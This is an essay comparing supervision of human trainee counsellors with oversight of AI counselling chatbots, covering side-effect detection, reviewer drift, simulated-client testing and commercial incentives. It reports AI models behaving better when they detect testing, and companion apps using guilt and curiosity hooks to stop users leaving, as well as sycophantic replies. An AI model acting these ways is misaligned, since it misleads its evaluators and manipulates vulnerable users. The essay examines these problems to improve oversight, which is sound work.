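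Engineers can look for side effects when they change a model. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a method for describing in writing how a changed model differs from the original. According to these descriptions, one altered model made more false statements, contradicted itself more, and corrected mistaken premises less often. The last change would matter in counselling, where a user may believe that everyone would be better off without them. The method is only a partial remedy, because someone still has to decide which differences matter and test whether the original fault has gone.

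Trainees do not always carry lessons forward either. Waller and Turner cite evidence that therapists become less effective in the years after qualifying, and most therapists believe they are better than average. A correction to a model at least lasts until the next update. But Williams and colleagues warn that patches are fragile because a new model may fail in a new way and need another patch.

### Relationships, identity and licences

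Supervision works partly because the trainee cares what her supervisor thinks. In a study of 128 people that Roscoe describes, supervisees said their best supervisors talked openly about themselves, were sensitive to others, and shared their view of what supervision was for. The worst were punitive and rarely used recordings. A good relationship makes it easier for a trainee to say she may have made a mistake.

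The relationship between supervisor and therapist can also hinder supervision. Waller and Turner suggest that some supervisors avoid challenging a therapist because they want to protect the relationship. Roscoe, Taylor and colleagues (2022) found signs that supervisees avoided parts of supervision when they did not feel safe with the supervisor. A person reviewing a chatbot can criticise its replies without worrying about damaging a relationship with it.

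A reviewer who finds that a chatbot flatters people still has to get somebody to fix it, and her relationship with that person matters. She may have to persuade a manager whose job is to make the chatbot popular. Her standards may also slip after she has read thousands of flattering replies. Roscoe recommends that a second person review a human supervisor's work, and the same remedy would suit the chatbot's reviewer. Someone outside the company could re-mark a sample of the conversations she has passed.

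Dana also has a professional identity and a licence to lose. When no one is watching, she may ask the extra question because that is what a good counsellor does, or because she fears the consequences of not asking. Williams and colleagues propose written values to supply the professional motive, but nobody has shown that such a clinical constitution makes a chatbot as dependable as a conscientious trainee. The threat of consequences has to apply to the company, through fines, lawsuits or losing permission to operate. These remedies depend on a court or regulator learning of the harm.

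Both trainees and models may behave differently under observation. Dana might prepare more carefully for a session she is recording. AI models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. The best remedy in both cases is to review ordinary sessions, chosen after they have taken place, which is easier with a chatbot because the company can keep every conversation.

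### Companies that profit from longer conversations

A counsellor is supposed to help clients until they no longer need her. A company that funds an AI counsellor through advertisements or subscriptions may earn more if clients never stop using it. Private therapists also earn more from clients who stay, but the company can test many ways of ending a conversation to find which one keeps people talking, and a therapist can't.

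De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, analysed 1,200 farewells to six popular companion apps, with an AI model playing the user. In 37% of cases the app's reply used a tactic to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt or a hint at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

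The 37% is a share of farewells, and most people leave without saying goodbye. In records of real conversations, users said goodbye in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, one of the six apps, and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If the rate across the six apps was in that range, about 4% to 9% of all conversations would include one of these replies. But the people who chatted longest were the most likely to say goodbye, so the heaviest users, who may most need to stop, would meet the tactics most often.

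These were companion apps, so the figures may not apply to a product built for therapy. But many people use these apps for emotional support, and an app's commercial side can be hard to separate from the user's relationship with the companion. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports that the app Replika showed the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and that the companion expressed pleasure when the user bought things for it.

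A reviewer would easily spot "Please don't leave," but the company may want to keep it. The company could stop using conversation length to measure success, and an outside auditor could check that it had. Companies also have some selfish reasons to do this, because De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. But that damage comes later, while the company can see the longer conversation in its figures the same day.

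### Users who leave for something else

If Dana's client doesn't like a supervised clinic, he can go to another counsellor, who will probably be licensed and bound by confidentiality, but someone who dislikes a chatbot's safeguards can switch to a product that has none.

Some users of companion apps resent safeguards. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes a revolt by Character.AI users over guardrails, advertisements and usage limits. Another 404 Media article reports that people frustrated by filters were making their own chatbots on less restricted sites, often for sexual conversations, though this took more technical skill. Neither article shows how many people switched, or whether people looking for counselling behave the same way.

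Even so, a company should count the people who leave. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 users of a chatbot come to serious harm, that oversight would reduce this to 5, and that the rate on an unsupervised alternative is 30. If a fraction *x* of users leave for the alternative, oversight does no good overall once

5(1 − *x*) + 30*x* = 10

which gives *x* = 20%. If fewer than one in five leave, oversight still prevents harm. If the people who leave are at higher risk than those who stay, it takes fewer of them to cancel the benefit.

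Applying the same rules to every product is the obvious remedy, but they can't reach a model that someone runs on a home computer. Companies can also choose safeguards that annoy people less. For most users, having a clinician read a few conversations afterwards is less intrusive than a chatbot that breaks off whenever someone sounds sad. The bluntest option is to close the service to a group. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). A critic quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* objected that the limit left the company's incentives unchanged and that adults were vulnerable too.

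### What a company can do that a supervisor can't

Dana's supervisor can only guess what the client would have said if Dana had asked about his brother. When a chatbot talks to a simulated client, a company can rerun the conversation from that point with the question added and see how the simulated client responds.

Weilnhammer and colleagues took chatbot conversations that had gone wrong, replaced the chatbot's first clearly concerning reply with a calmer one, and let the conversations continue. They also continued the original versions for comparison. After the calmer reply, the chatbot's next message was less concerning, and a difference remained over five further exchanges. In a separate test, they rewrote the user's preceding message instead, and the chatbot's reply improved. Experiments like these can show which message started the trouble, whereas a supervisor watching a video has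 to rely on judgement.

A company can also test a chatbot on simulated clients before any real person uses it. *TherapyGym* (2026) points out that testing on real patients would expose them repeatedly to poor models. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) uses teenage cases written by clinicians and varies one thing at a time, such as how much the teenager reveals or whether she accepts an offer of help. A chatbot might respond well to a girl who says she is cutting herself and badly to the same girl when she mentions only that she wears long sleeves in summer. A trainee may not meet both versions of a case in a year of practice.

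After an AI is corrected, engineers can rerun the failed case and all its variants the same afternoon and, if the results are good, release the correction to every user at once. A supervisor who finds a better way to ask about suicide has to teach it to one trainee at a time.

When 27 clinicians judged 488 of Weilnhammer and colleagues' exchanges with simulated clients, they rated 80% as broadly plausible or genuine and only 1% as clearly artificial. But *SimAI* (2026) cautions that simulated patients may not capture the variety of real ones. Many tests are also short. According to *TherapyProbe* (2026), 77% of studies of chatbots built on language models had gone no further than scripted tests, which typically judge a single reply.

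The test also has to use the product that people will use. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the chatbots through the interface for programmers, as most researchers do, because it is faster and easier to control. Kirgis and colleagues compared that interface with the ordinary ChatGPT website. GPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as often on the website, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse there. A company that tested only through the programmers' interface could therefore release a chatbot that was less safe than it appeared in testing.
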